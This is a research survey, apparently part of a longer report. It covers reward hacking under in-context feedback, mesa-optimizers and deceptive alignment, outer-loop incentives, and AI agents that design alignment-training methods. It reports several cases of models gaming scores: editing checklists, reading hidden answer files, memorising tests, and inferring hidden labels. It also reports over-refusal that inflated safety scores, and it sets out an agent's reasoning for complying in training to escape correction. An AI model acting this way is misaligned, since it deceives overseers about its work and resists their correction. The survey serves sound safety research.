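In an early demonstration, Alexander Pan and colleagues had a language model repeatedly revise tweets to increase engagement, and the tweets also became more toxic. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Jane Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), from a separate group, tested whether a judge's scores can become misleading. GPT-3.5 revised 23 college application essays over five rounds and also judged them. Its scores rose and stayed high, while scores from human readers using the same criteria fell in the last round.

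A fresh copy of the judge, given one essay at a time, produced scores close to the human ones. The inflation therefore came from the shared conversation, not simply from using a language model as a judge. When the author and judge received different amounts of the history, the gap between the judge's scores and the human readers' scores was no longer statistically significant. The problem was milder with GPT-4.

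Feedback can also lead a model to a hack that it would almost never try on its first attempt. In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) gave models a task in which the only way to get a high reward was to edit a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. GPT-4o-mini never did this in 10,000 separate attempts. When it was shown its reward and told to reflect before trying again, it found the hack in 2% of conversations. For other models, the rate rose from just above zero to as much as 97%. These rates do not apply to ordinary tasks, in which honest work can succeed.

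In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) had models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with memory of earlier games. The models could win honestly or open a hidden file that contained the answer, and software recorded whether they opened it. GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often played several games before their first hack, but almost always hacked again after that. Roth and colleagues call the behavior "addictive", but a simpler explanation is that the models had learned where the file was.

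*COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that feedback can spoil good work. The researchers gave models programming problems and swapped the expected outputs of two test cases, so that no correct program could pass them. All six models got worse over repeated attempts, often by abandoning a correct program after seeing a wrong test result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept improving on the original problems but kept getting worse on the altered ones, so the wrong feedback must have caused its decline. For most models, the most common error was to reinterpret the problem so that the wrong tests made sense. This can be reasonable when the model has reason to trust the tests, and it makes the failure hard to recognize as hacking.

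Reinforcement learning made the models more likely to follow bad feedback. After Qwen3 8B was trained on programming tasks with correct tests, its hacking errors rose from 229 to 855. Training had rewarded the model for relying on feedback, which is useful only when the feedback is right.

Newer benchmarks measure how often agents hack when they can check their own score as they work. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) planted shortcuts in prediction tasks. In one task, the same users appeared in the training and public test data, so an agent could look up a user's earlier values instead of predicting new ones. This raised the public score but did not help on a hidden test with new users. Seven agents, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, hacked in 57.1% of runs across all tasks.

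In *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), agents built large programs and passed nearly all the tests they could see, but did much worse on hidden tests that combined the same features. The gap was about 43 to 48 percentage points for Claude Code, and further rounds of work did not reliably close it for any agent. One agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of memorized test inputs. Most cases are less clear, because a program can also fail a hidden test through an ordinary bug. Neither benchmark includes agents that work without a visible score, so the results do not separate what an agent learns during a task from habits it acquired in training.

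### What the defenses achieve

Warnings in the prompt have had mixed results, and the largest measured improvements come from marking the source of the text or from further training:

| Defense | What the researchers measured | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| System message that marks the examples as untrusted evidence (Liu and colleagues) | Misaligned answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40–56% | 0% |
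| Training on wrong test results as well as right ones (Chen and colleagues, *COBALT*) | Hacking errors by Qwen3 8B | 855 | 85 |
| Warning against invalid shortcuts (Prasad and colleagues) | Runs with hacking, seven agents | 60.2% | 54.0% |
| Asking the agent to judge the validity of each experiment (Prasad and colleagues) | Runs with hacking | 55.6% | 56.3% |

With the system message, none of the 105 answers in each of the four conditions was misaligned. Liu and colleagues did not test the message against attacks optimized to defeat it or spread over several turns. The training on wrong test results had a small drawback, because the model became slower to accept feedback and did slightly worse on a separate set of programming problems.

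Most of the benefit from the warning against shortcuts came from GPT-5.4, whose hacking rate fell by 24.4 percentage points, while DeepSeek V4 Pro hacked more often with the warning than without it. Agents usually recognized the problem in their own transcripts, so reminding them of it may add little. Roth and colleagues found that explicitly forbidding hacks lowered the rate for all five models they tested but did not bring it to zero. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) reports that prompting with a list of principles worked well in coding tasks, but the researchers expect such prompts to work less well over long contexts. They also tested methods that monitor a model's activations and change them only when the activations strongly indicate hacking.

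Anwar and colleagues used adversarial training to protect models against altered regression examples. The models were trained on prompts that an attacker had already changed. Training on prompts with three altered examples also gave significant protection when seven were altered. Adding this training at the end worked about as well as using it from the start. Protection against altered labels somewhat reduced accuracy on clean prompts, while protection against altered inputs reduced it very little. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) gives theoretical support for this approach in a simple classification problem and also finds a trade-off between accuracy and robustness there. Neither result shows that the method would protect a language model, whose prompts contain far more varied data.

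### Does the damage end with the conversation?

Learning from the prompt does not change the model's weights, so the next user gets the original model. This is an advantage over bad fine-tuning, which affects every later user until the developer replaces the weights. But ending the conversation does not undo what an agent did during it, and what the agent learned can persist outside the weights.

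Agents often save code and notes for later use. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained small models with RL until they cheated on programming tests, for example by adding a configuration file that reported failed tests as passed. They then showed the cheating code to other models as examples while those models worked on different problems. These are the percentages of the second models' programs that contained a confirmed hack:

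| Model that saw the examples | 3 examples | 10 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5 | 84.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1 | 76.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1 | 17.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

A cruder hack, which made the test program quit early and report success, spread much less. Hu and colleagues suggest this is because the configuration file in the other hack looked like a normal part of a test setup.

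The hacks also spread through shared memory, and some outlasted the agent that introduced them. In one experiment, each new agent saw only programs from the agent before it. Honest solutions gradually diluted the hacks on the full set of problems, but the hacks persisted in several models on hard problems, where honest solutions were scarce. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, early quitting became more common along the chain, and the code included more persuasive justifications for it. Code review reduced the number of hacks that got through, but separate reviewing agents sometimes rejected honest solutions too.

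What a model learns from a prompt can also enter its weights if developers train it on its outputs. McKee-Reid and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on its own high-scoring answers to a series of tasks that it could cheat on. When the original model had found those answers by reflecting on its rewards, the fine-tuned model sometimes rewrote its own reward function in a later task without reflecting again. This happened in two of three training runs, and very rarely in those. It never happened when the answers came from single attempts, but with so few runs the difference could be due to chance.

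## What the outer loop rewards and what it produces

An outer loop scores a learning rule by its results, regardless of how the rule gets them. This allows two different problems. The rule might search for outcomes that suit its own objective, which happened to agree with the score during meta-training. Or it might have no objective and still push the models it trains, or the data they learn from, in a direction nobody chose.

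### The argument for mesa-optimizers

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, made the best-known case that training can produce systems with objectives of their own. Their argument applies to any process that selects systems by performance, whether it adjusts a single model or a whole learning rule:

1. Training selects a system by how its outputs score on the training tasks. They call this score the base objective.
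2. On some tasks, a system that searches for good outputs while it runs will score better than one that follows fixed habits. Training may then select a mesa-optimizer.
3. A search needs an objective. Nobody writes this mesa-objective down, and training only requires that pursuing it leads to a high score on the training tasks.
4. Many objectives meet that requirement and disagree elsewhere, so a mesa-optimizer may work competently toward the wrong outcome in a new situation.

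Steps 3 and 4 follow from how the selection works. If the mesa-optimizer acts perfectly on its objective, training chooses weights θ so that

θ maximizes O_base(π), where π is the policy that maximizes O_mesa

The mesa-objective affects the outer loop's choice only through the policy π, so two mesa-objectives that lead to the same behavior in training get the same score.

Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In those mazes, the agent earns the same reward whether its objective is to reach doors or to reach red things. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent whose objective is to reach red things will navigate skillfully to a red object instead of a door. They call such a system pseudo-aligned. The inner alignment problem is making the mesa-objective match the training score, and the outer alignment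 problem is making the training score match what people want.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" treats deceptive alignment as its most worrying case. Suppose an agent wants to reach corner B of a room, but training rewards it for reaching corner A. It will run five times, and its trainers will correct its objective if it goes to B in either of the first two runs. The agent reaches B three times if it goes to A in those two runs, but only once if it goes to B immediately. An agent will reason this way only if its objective extends beyond the next weight update, it knows roughly what training selects for, and it expects the threat of correction to end.

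### When search pays off

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate step 2 with a simple model. An environment contains N kinds of situation, and each needs a completely different policy. Training can apply P units of optimization in total. It spends f(x) of them on building a system that applies x units itself whenever it runs, and it spreads the rest over the N situations. Each situation then receives

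(P − f(x))/N + x

They assume that training finds the x that makes this sum largest. With P = 1,000 and, for illustration, f(x) = x², these are the best choices:

| Kinds of situation (N) | Units from training | Units from the system's own search (x) | Share from its own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 499.5 | 1 | 0.2% |
| 20 | 45 | 10 | 18% |
| 200 | 0 | 31.6 | 100% |

Training must divide its effort among all the situations, but the system can focus its whole search on the one it faces. This model is crude because real situations share a lot of structure, but AutoML-Zero produced a similar pattern. Its programs memorized the answer when there was one teacher network and learned from examples when there were 100, so more variety moved the work of finding the answer from the outer loop into the program.

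According to Hubinger and colleagues, several other conditions affect whether a model learns to search. A preference for short programs favors search, because a general path-finding method can be shorter than a list of turns through a long maze. Large models and models with memory have more room for a search algorithm. Tasks that involve predicting people may also favor search, since people plan. Narrow tasks and built-in search algorithms reduce the benefit of learning to search. Limits on running time also reduce it, but if a mesa-optimizer arises anyway, they favor one with a simple substitute objective, because working out what serves the real objective takes time.

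Gradual training might also fail to reach a search algorithm that would score well, because a partly formed one may bring no benefit. Hubinger and colleagues called their work speculative and left open the possibility that mesa-optimizers are very unlikely.

### Do discovered rules search?

*Risks from Learned Optimization* defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or similar options for ones that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. A bottle cap doesn't qualify, even though it keeps water in a bottle very well, because its designer did the search that led to its shape.

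The definition separates mesa-optimizers from learned optimizers. Hubinger and colleagues explicitly exclude systems like the 2016 LSTM optimizer because people built them to optimize, whereas a mesa-optimizer searches because searching helped with some other task.

Celo2's update network is an MLP, a fixed function that neither compares alternatives nor receives the loss. The training run does search through possible weights, but the user supplies the loss that guides it. A learned update rule can still behave as if it had a slightly different objective from the user's, as the 2020 optimizer from Metz and colleagues did when it favored small weights. Hubinger and colleagues call an objective inferred from behavior a behavioral objective, and a system can have one without any internal search.

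VeLO is a less clear case. Its LSTM retains memory for the whole run, its inputs track whether the loss is falling, and its meta-training tasks were very varied. These conditions favor search, but there appears to be no published evidence that VeLO plans ahead, and no published attempt to test whether it does.

**Evolved programs.** Lion's formula contains no search. The best AutoML-Zero program comes closer to being a mesa-optimizer. The outer loop scored only the program's predictions, yet the program improves its own weights by following a gradient. This counts as search under a loose reading of the definition of a mesa-optimizer, but not under a strict one, because the code never computes a loss or compares two candidates. Under either reading, the program's objective is narrow and visible in the code.

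DiscoRL's meta-network has fixed weights while it trains agents, but it has memory and was trained in complex, varied environments. Nobody appears to have tested it for internal search. A more immediate concern, whether or not it searches, is that the reward affects an agent's policy only through the targets the meta-network sets. If the meta-network handles an unfamiliar kind of reward badly, the agent could become good at something its reward doesn't favor. This would look like pseudo-alignment from outside, even though the meta-network might have no objective.

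Among in-context learners, the small transformers that von Oswald and colleagues called mesa-optimizers have a narrow, known objective, while language models are more flexible. *What is inner alignment?* points out that a language model uses a learned optimizer when someone describes an optimization task in words and asks the model to reason step by step.

*What is inner alignment?* therefore describes a case in which the objective comes from the prompt. Deceptive alignment depends on whether a model also has objectives that persist from one prompt to the next, which is a separate question. A network of eight-unit layers that takes gradient averages as input cannot reason about its own training, and of these four kinds of system, only language models clearly can.

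Some of these answers depend on what counts as optimization, and Hubinger and colleagues acknowledged that no formal specification of it existed. For the update networks and programs in use today, though, the more realistic danger is a rule that has no aims but shapes other systems in unintended ways.

### Hidden incentives to change the data

An outer loop can cause trouble even when neither the rule nor the model plans anything. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies learners that can change their own future data. For example, a score based on accuracy rewards a news site for improving its click predictions, whether it does so by understanding its readers better or by driving away the readers who are hard to predict.

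Krueger and colleagues say that an incentive for a behavior is present if the behavior would raise the score. The incentive is revealed if a learner with plenty of capacity and training would learn the behavior, and hidden if it would not. They asked whether adding an outer loop can reveal a hidden incentive without any change to the score.

The first test is a prediction problem. At each step, a learner guesses two random numbers that both average zero, so guessing zero for both minimizes the expected error at that step. But if its guess for the second number exceeds 0.5, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step. Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. Always guessing zero for both gives an average squared error of 1 + 1 = 2. Always guessing zero for the first and just over 0.5 for the second gives about 0 + 1.25 = 1.25. Ordinary gradient descent doesn't find this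 strategy, because it responds only to the current error, and moving the second guess away from zero increases that error.

The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 1/2 more now but lowers the next round's reward by 1. The inner loop used a discount factor of zero, so it was supposed to maximize only the current reward, which means defecting. Cooperation counts as failure in this test, even though it sounds like good behavior, because the agent is giving up reward now to change its future circumstances.

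Krueger and colleagues used population-based training for the outer loop. It runs many learners in parallel and scores them at regular intervals on their latest step. It then replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, including their weights, and randomly adjusts settings such as the step size.

The standard learners passed both tests without an outer loop but often failed with population-based training, particularly when the population was large and the intervals were short. They failed because, as the table shows, a steady defector is earning −1/2 after several rounds, while a steady cooperator is earning 0. The outer loop therefore copies the cooperator, even though every inner-loop update favors defection.

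That explanation requires the outer loop to act less often than every step, but failures also occurred when it acted after every step. Krueger and colleagues suspected a second cause, a correlation between an agent's current move and its previous one. An agent that usually cooperates mostly receives the rewards for repeating a move, which are 0 for cooperating and −1/2 for defecting, so cooperation looks better than it is.

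They tested the two explanations separately:

- They replaced population-based training with an outer loop that used a standard RL method to maximize the total reward over an interval. Agents failed only when the interval was longer than one step, as the first explanation predicts.
- They ran Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, with a discount factor of zero and no outer loop. Ten of 30 agents learned to cooperate most of the time. This happened only when the researchers gave the agents a particular starting state and one artificial memory of defecting.

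An outer loop is therefore not the only way to reveal a hidden incentive, although Q-learning needed a contrived start.

#### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues also proposed a remedy called context swapping. With N learners and N copies of the environment, each learner moves to the next copy after every step. If a learner cooperates, the benefit goes to the next learner to arrive, so cooperating no longer improves a learner's score relative to the others. Swapping brought failures close to the level without an outer loop. The main exception was a population of ten with an update after every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. All the Q-learning agents passed with swapping.

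The remedy didn't work in a more realistic simulation of news recommendation. Readers became more interested in whatever topic the system put at the top, and types of reader who liked the top article used the service more. A small network learned to predict clicks, either alone or in a population of 20, where the outer loop regularly replaced the weakest networks. Over 20 paired trials, the outer loop improved predictions faster, but readers' interests also changed faster and further. The audience usually ended up being almost entirely one type of reader.

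Higher accuracy alone doesn't explain the difference. Among systems with more than 60% accuracy, those with the outer loop had changed their audiences more than equally accurate systems without it. Below 60%, the systems with the outer loop had changed their audiences less. Swapping had little effect on these changes, probably because the copies of the audience came to differ, so a system that suited one no longer suited another.

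The simulation builds in the influence on readers, and its results depend on settings such as having the audience change faster than individual interests do. It is good evidence that an outer loop can amplify such influence, but it cannot show how large the effect would be on a real site.

The population-based training in these experiments copies weights, so it can directly select a model that has changed its data. An outer loop that discovers an update rule changes only that rule, so its influence is less direct. Celo2 was meta-trained on fixed sets of images, which no optimizer could alter, so the incentive to change the data was absent. It would be present if someone meta-trained an optimizer on a live recommendation service and scored it over weeks of use. A developer can reduce the risk by choosing what information the outer loop receives and how far ahead it scores the optimizer.

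### Should people search for learning algorithms at all?

Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, proposed a much more ambitious search, in which an AI-generating algorithm would discover network architectures, learning algorithms and training environments together. Most researchers instead try to invent the components of intelligence one at a time, and someone will eventually have to combine them. Clune pointed out that learned components have repeatedly replaced hand-designed ones, as in computer vision from about 2012, and that evolution produced human intelligence through an undirected search. He thought his approach was more likely to reach general AI first, but he was highly uncertain.

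Clune also thought it was more dangerous than building AI by hand. Someone might combine the right ingredients without realizing it and get a sudden jump in ability. The result would probably be harder to understand, and its makers would have less control over its values. If fierce competition in a simulated world sped up the search, it could also favor violence and deception. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophy paper, describes a common reply to worries about selfish AI, that the comparison with evolved creatures does not hold for systems that people create. That reply is much weaker for a system produced by a competition for survival.

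He published the proposal anyway because he expected society to pursue the fastest route once it was possible, and thought people should know the risks beforehand. That argument supports studying the risks more than it supports his call for more researchers to work on the method, since their work could make the danger arrive sooner.

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) examine the control problem in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*. They distinguish the experimenter's goal, the incentives that drive the search, and what the resulting agents pursue. In ordinary training, the incentive is usually a direct version of the goal, such as accuracy for a classifier. In an open-ended search, which keeps producing new kinds of solution, the incentive may be only a guess about which conditions will lead to something useful. Evolution, for example, produced intelligence by rewarding survival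 and reproduction.

Ecoffet and colleagues use evolution to question a basic assumption of inner alignment, that a mismatch between what a search rewards and what it produces is bad. They argue that such a mismatch can be good, since people value art, justice and knowledge partly because their aims diverged from reproduction. This is a fair point about evolution, whose incentive nobody would choose as a goal. But it offers developers little reassurance, because an uncontrolled mismatch could just as easily be harmful.

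They make few confident recommendations but propose experiments to test how controllable such searches are. One is to stop a search partway, continue it several times with different random seeds, and measure how far the results diverge. Another is to test whether a search can find every solution on a desired list without ever producing one from a forbidden list. Attempts to control biological systems have had mixed results. Breeders made foxes tame in about 30 generations, but cane toads released in Australia did great ecological damage and didn't solve the original problem.

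Later papers disagree about how far existing safety methods will apply to open-ended search. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) describes this kind of search as an aggressive form of exploration and suggests that methods for safe exploration in RL might help. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) describes alignment as a distinct problem here because there is no fixed objective to align. Constraints that work early in a search may stop working as the system changes, so people would have to keep updating them.

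### Byrnes's case against expecting it

Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, questioned whether such a search would produce general AI in the first place. He was arguing against a scenario in which an automated search does most of the design work and delivers a finished intelligence that its makers don't understand. He gave three main reasons:

- **Suitability.** Automated design works best for algorithms that are quick to run and extremely complicated, such as image classifiers. Learning algorithms are slow to run and rest on fairly simple principles, so people are well placed to design them.
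- **Time.** An algorithm that builds up knowledge of the world from nothing might need weeks or months for each trial. The outer loop would get so little information from so few trials that it could only adjust settings in a human design.
- **Efficiency.** A search that has to build everything from one kind of operation, such as matrix multiplication, would produce an algorithm that runs far more slowly than a human design. Byrnes expected a slowdown of several orders of magnitude.

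Commenters challenged all of this. One listed searches that had invented learning methods, including AutoML-Zero and a 2021 search by Co-Reyes and colleagues that rediscovered a standard form of bootstrapping. Byrnes replied that Co-Reyes and colleagues had searched only for a loss function containing at most 104 bits of information, and that people had written the thousands of lines of code around it. That space holds about 2 × 10³¹ formulas, but its designers had made sure that it included the known method. Another commenter expected the slowdown to be well under tenfold.

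In 2021, Byrnes said he knew of no state-of-the-art learning algorithm that had come from a search over fundamentally new designs. DiscoRL has since weakened that argument. Lehman (2025), a co-author of the 2020 safety paper, noted in a *Nature* commentary that until then human programmers had mainly designed learning algorithms. DiscoRL's rule is much closer to the black box that Byrnes doubted a search could produce. But people still chose the agent's outputs, the form of the loss and the use of gradient descent, so DiscoRL is a partial counterexample. It also concerns agents that play games.

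In-context learning is a bigger problem for Byrnes's position. Pretraining is an automated search, and it has produced models that learn from a prompt by methods researchers still don't fully understand. The argument about time doesn't apply, because each inner loop is one quick pass through a text and the outer loop runs an enormous number of them. Byrnes discussed this possibility in 2021 and called his case against it probably the weakest part of his overall argument. He doubted that such a model could keep expanding its knowledge without further training, and he noted that its context was finite.

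Language models also let an outer loop do more with few trials. The search by Sygkounas and colleagues ran for only ten generations, but its language model had already been trained on much of what people know about learning algorithms, so the information in the resulting rule didn't have to come from the trials. Byrnes's estimate doesn't cover this way of discovering rules with fewer trials, although rules written as code are also easier to read than the black box he had in mind.

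Byrnes did not think human design would make AI safe, and he expected very difficult inner alignment problems either way. He disagrees with Clune mainly about which problems to prepare for. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* makes a related objection to the idea that training will suddenly produce an inner learner that improves much faster than the training process. People did improve much faster than evolution, but the essay attributes this to causes specific to evolution.

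Researchers are also building systems that search for ways to improve themselves. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Meta's Hyperagents could change their own method of selecting promising variants in early experiments. The resulting methods beat random selection but not carefully hand-designed ones. The outermost loop and the set of tasks stayed fixed, and the researchers ran everything in isolated environments under human oversight. They warned that more capable versions might change faster than people can check them, or exploit weaknesses in the evaluation without getting better at the real task.

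## Alignment training methods found by AI agents

After pretraining, developers train a language model further so that it tells the truth, refuses dangerous requests and otherwise behaves as they intend. AI agents have begun to find methods for this alignment training too. In the outer loop, agents propose methods and build on those that score well on safety tests, which are run on models trained with each method in the inner loop. Automated discovery is riskier for alignment training than for other kinds of training because developers use such scores to judge whether a model is safe. A flawed method could raise the score but leave the model unsafe, and nobody would have a reason to look further.

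### DiscoPOP

Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 invent losses for preference training. In this kind of training, a model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one that a person preferred and one that the person rejected. The loss compares the model with a frozen copy from before this stage:

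ρ = log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l))

Here w is the preferred answer and l the rejected one, π is the probability that the model gives an answer, and π₀ is the frozen copy's probability. The difference ρ starts at zero and rises as the model moves toward the preferred answer. Direct preference optimization, a standard hand-designed method, minimizes the loss log(1 + exp(−βρ)), which falls whenever ρ rises. The user chooses β.

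GPT-4 saw several established losses with their scores and wrote a new one as code. Software checked the code, trained a language model with it and reported the model's score back to GPT-4. The score came from MT-Bench, a set of conversations that GPT-4 also graded. After about 100 losses, Lu and colleagues tested the best ones on other tasks and picked one, which they named DiscoPOP:

L = (1 − s) log(1 + exp(−βρ)) + s exp(−βρ), with s = 1/(1 + exp(−βρ/0.05))

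As ρ rises, s shifts the weight from the first term to the second. With β = 0.05, the two losses have these values:

| ρ | Direct preference optimization | DiscoPOP |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.974 | 0.974 |
| −2.4 | 0.755 | 0.786 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.847 |
| 1.4 | 0.659 | 0.878 |
| 10 | 0.474 | 0.607 |

The DiscoPOP loss has a local minimum near ρ = −2.4 and a local maximum near ρ = 1.4, so it is not convex. Training starts between them at ρ = 0, where the loss falls as ρ falls, so each pair initially pushes the model toward the rejected answer. Lu and colleagues found this surprising and suggested that it might add useful randomness.

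DiscoPOP still worked well with the β used in the search. In one test, a model trained with it beat GPT-4 13.2% of the time, compared with 11.2% for a model trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), although each figure has a standard error of about one percentage point. DiscoPOP was slightly worse than DPO at summarizing forum posts.

In another test, the model was supposed to write positive film reviews. With β = 0.01, it got stuck writing mostly negative ones, and Lu and colleagues suspect that training had settled in the dip. With β at 2.5 or 5, the loss spiked and the model collapsed. The search had used only β = 0.05, so its scores didn't reflect either failure.

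The search score was also a poor predictor of which loss would work best. DiscoPOP ranked sixth by search score among the seven discovered losses that Lu and colleagues list. On a second test, the model trained with the top-scoring loss beat its starting model in 72.1% of comparisons, while the model trained with direct preference optimization did so in 78.7%.

### Learning from a weak teacher

GPT-4 only wrote the loss functions, and fixed software did the rest. Newer agents also run the experiments. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) describes an agent that fine-tunes a model to repair safety failures such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents more freedom and an open research problem.

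The problem is how people could train models that know more than they do. In the experiment, a small model with half a billion weights plays the part of the people. It labels which of two chat answers is better, and a student model with four billion weights has to learn from those labels, including the wrong ones. The score is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

(student − teacher) / (student trained on correct labels − teacher)

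If the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct labels would be right 80% of the time, a method that gets the student to 75% recovers 0.75 of the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 0.23. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. This took 800 hours of combined agent time and cost about $18,000. The agents shared their findings, and each began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion. Without those suggestions, they soon settled on similar ideas and made less progress. A fixed workflow also limited their progress because it stopped them from running small tests of an idea before a full experiment.

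One of their methods, which recovered 0.78, uses the teacher's confidence and the untrained student's predictions to estimate how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be right. It then trains the student on the corrected labels and uses the trained student to help correct them again.

The agents could submit unlimited attempts and saw a score for each, so the 0.97 comes from a test they had used for feedback. Results on other kinds of data are better evidence. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on math and 0.47 on programming, which was still twice the human baseline. The second-best method recovered 0.75 on math but made the student worse on programming. The researchers could adjust a method's settings for the new data but not its design.

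Wen and colleagues also tried the label-correcting method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. They suspect the gain was small because their way of reading the model's preferences was too simple. Anthropic says this experiment tested the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues say it tested the one that scored 0.78. The production result is therefore weak evidence about the method that scored 0.97.

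### How the agents gamed the score

Wen and colleagues kept the correct labels off the agents' computers and tried to remove easy patterns from the data. The agents still found ways to score well without solving the problem. On math, they noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so the student could follow it and ignore the teacher. On programming, they ran the code to see whether it worked. They also trained with many random seeds and kept the model that scored best by chance, and they used changes in the score between submissions to work out some of the hidden labels.

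None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught.

Limiting the number of submissions worked against the agents' tricks only when the limit was around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of research. At any practical limit, the agents planned their submissions more carefully and used the same tricks. A limit reduces how many scores the agents see, but each score still gives them information about the hidden labels. Some tricks, such as running the programs, don't depend on the score.

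Harder math and programming questions didn't reveal the shortcuts either, because the same patterns held in them. A method that relies on such a pattern would be useless for supervising a more capable model on problems that lack it.

### Ten alignment failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, extended the approach to ten problems. An earlier version was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the narrower title fits the evidence better because the study covers only failures that researchers already know how to measure.

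For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each method was limited to one GPU and about 30 minutes to train an open model with two to seven billion weights. The agents could not use benchmark questions or train the model on answers generated by themselves or any larger model.

For each benchmark b, the researchers measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score a method closed:

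closed(b) = (score(b) − baseline(b)) / (1 − baseline(b))

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five benchmarks. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, the ordinary average is 57%, but the geometric mean is only 40%. If it closes nothing on the third, the geometric mean is zero. A method therefore has to improve every benchmark to score well. The first version of the paper gives the best result for each failure:

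| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for what the user wants | 96 |
| Deception | States something false under pressure, against its own belief | 82 |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79 |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request in disguise | 67 |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60 |
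| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 57 |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41 |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40 |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39 |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26 |

On a benchmark that the agents never saw, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. The gains also held when the researchers applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

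The other check used Petri, an auditing tool in which one language model invents scenarios to provoke bad behavior and another grades the conversation. The models trained with the agents' methods did better than untrained ones for almost every type of failure and conversation length. This test is the least affected by selection, because the researchers had used the held-out benchmark to choose which methods to audit.

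Using several benchmarks was essential. When agents worked on only one prompt-injection benchmark, their best method closed 70.9% of the gap there but only 2.0% on a second benchmark, and it widened the gap on a third by 11.9%. The same happened with jailbreaks. This is meta-overfitting, which also appeared in the search that found Lion, except that the agents overfit to a safety score instead of a training loss.

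Even with several benchmarks, a higher score didn't always mean a safer model. Chen and colleagues audited four deception methods from different parts of the ranking. On Petri's scale, where lower is safer, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method near the middle of the ranking scored 5.4, and the winner scored 5.7. The last two scores are too close to separate, so the winner may be no safer than the mid-ranked method. The lowest-ranked of the four scored 8.1, worse than the untrained model, even though its benchmark score was slightly positive.

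### The price of a higher safety score

A model can look safer by refusing more. In a separate experiment, 12 agents spent a week trying to fix ten failures at once in a model with 32 billion weights. The best method that passed every check scored 21.6. Another scored 48.0, but the researchers rejected it because its model refused too many harmless requests. Excessive refusal was a reason for 69 of the 73 rejections. Without that check, the search would have selected a much less helpful model, and the result would have looked like a large gain in safety.

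The main study also checked general abilities, but only loosely. Instruction-following got worse for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The methods still passed the check because its tests were small and could only detect drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. The methods improved safety on the tests that Chen and colleagues used, but some of these gains came with a noticeable loss in instruction-following.

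### What the agents proposed

Most of the methods refined existing techniques. For sycophancy, 98% of the proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a previously published approach. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimization.

The winning method for deception shows how such a refinement can matter. A model may know that Canberra is the capital of Australia but agree that it is Sydney when a prompt includes that claim. The agents trained the model to repeat its own honest answer under this pressure. Because this alone might teach it to contradict anything a user adds, they included matched examples that differed only in whether the added claim was true. The model had to correct the false claim and accept the true one. The best human proposal also trained the model toward its own honest answers, but relied more on examples where the model had already given in.

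In one case study on sycophancy, the choice of training loss mattered more than the data. Agents that could build any dataset but had to use ordinary supervised training closed only 4.5% of the gap. When they could also train the model to match the output probabilities of a frozen copy of itself, they closed 18.7%. With no restrictions they closed 26.4%, mostly by altering the copy's internal activations to make it less sycophantic before the model learned from it. Each condition had only one run, but the differences are large.

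### The comparison with human researchers

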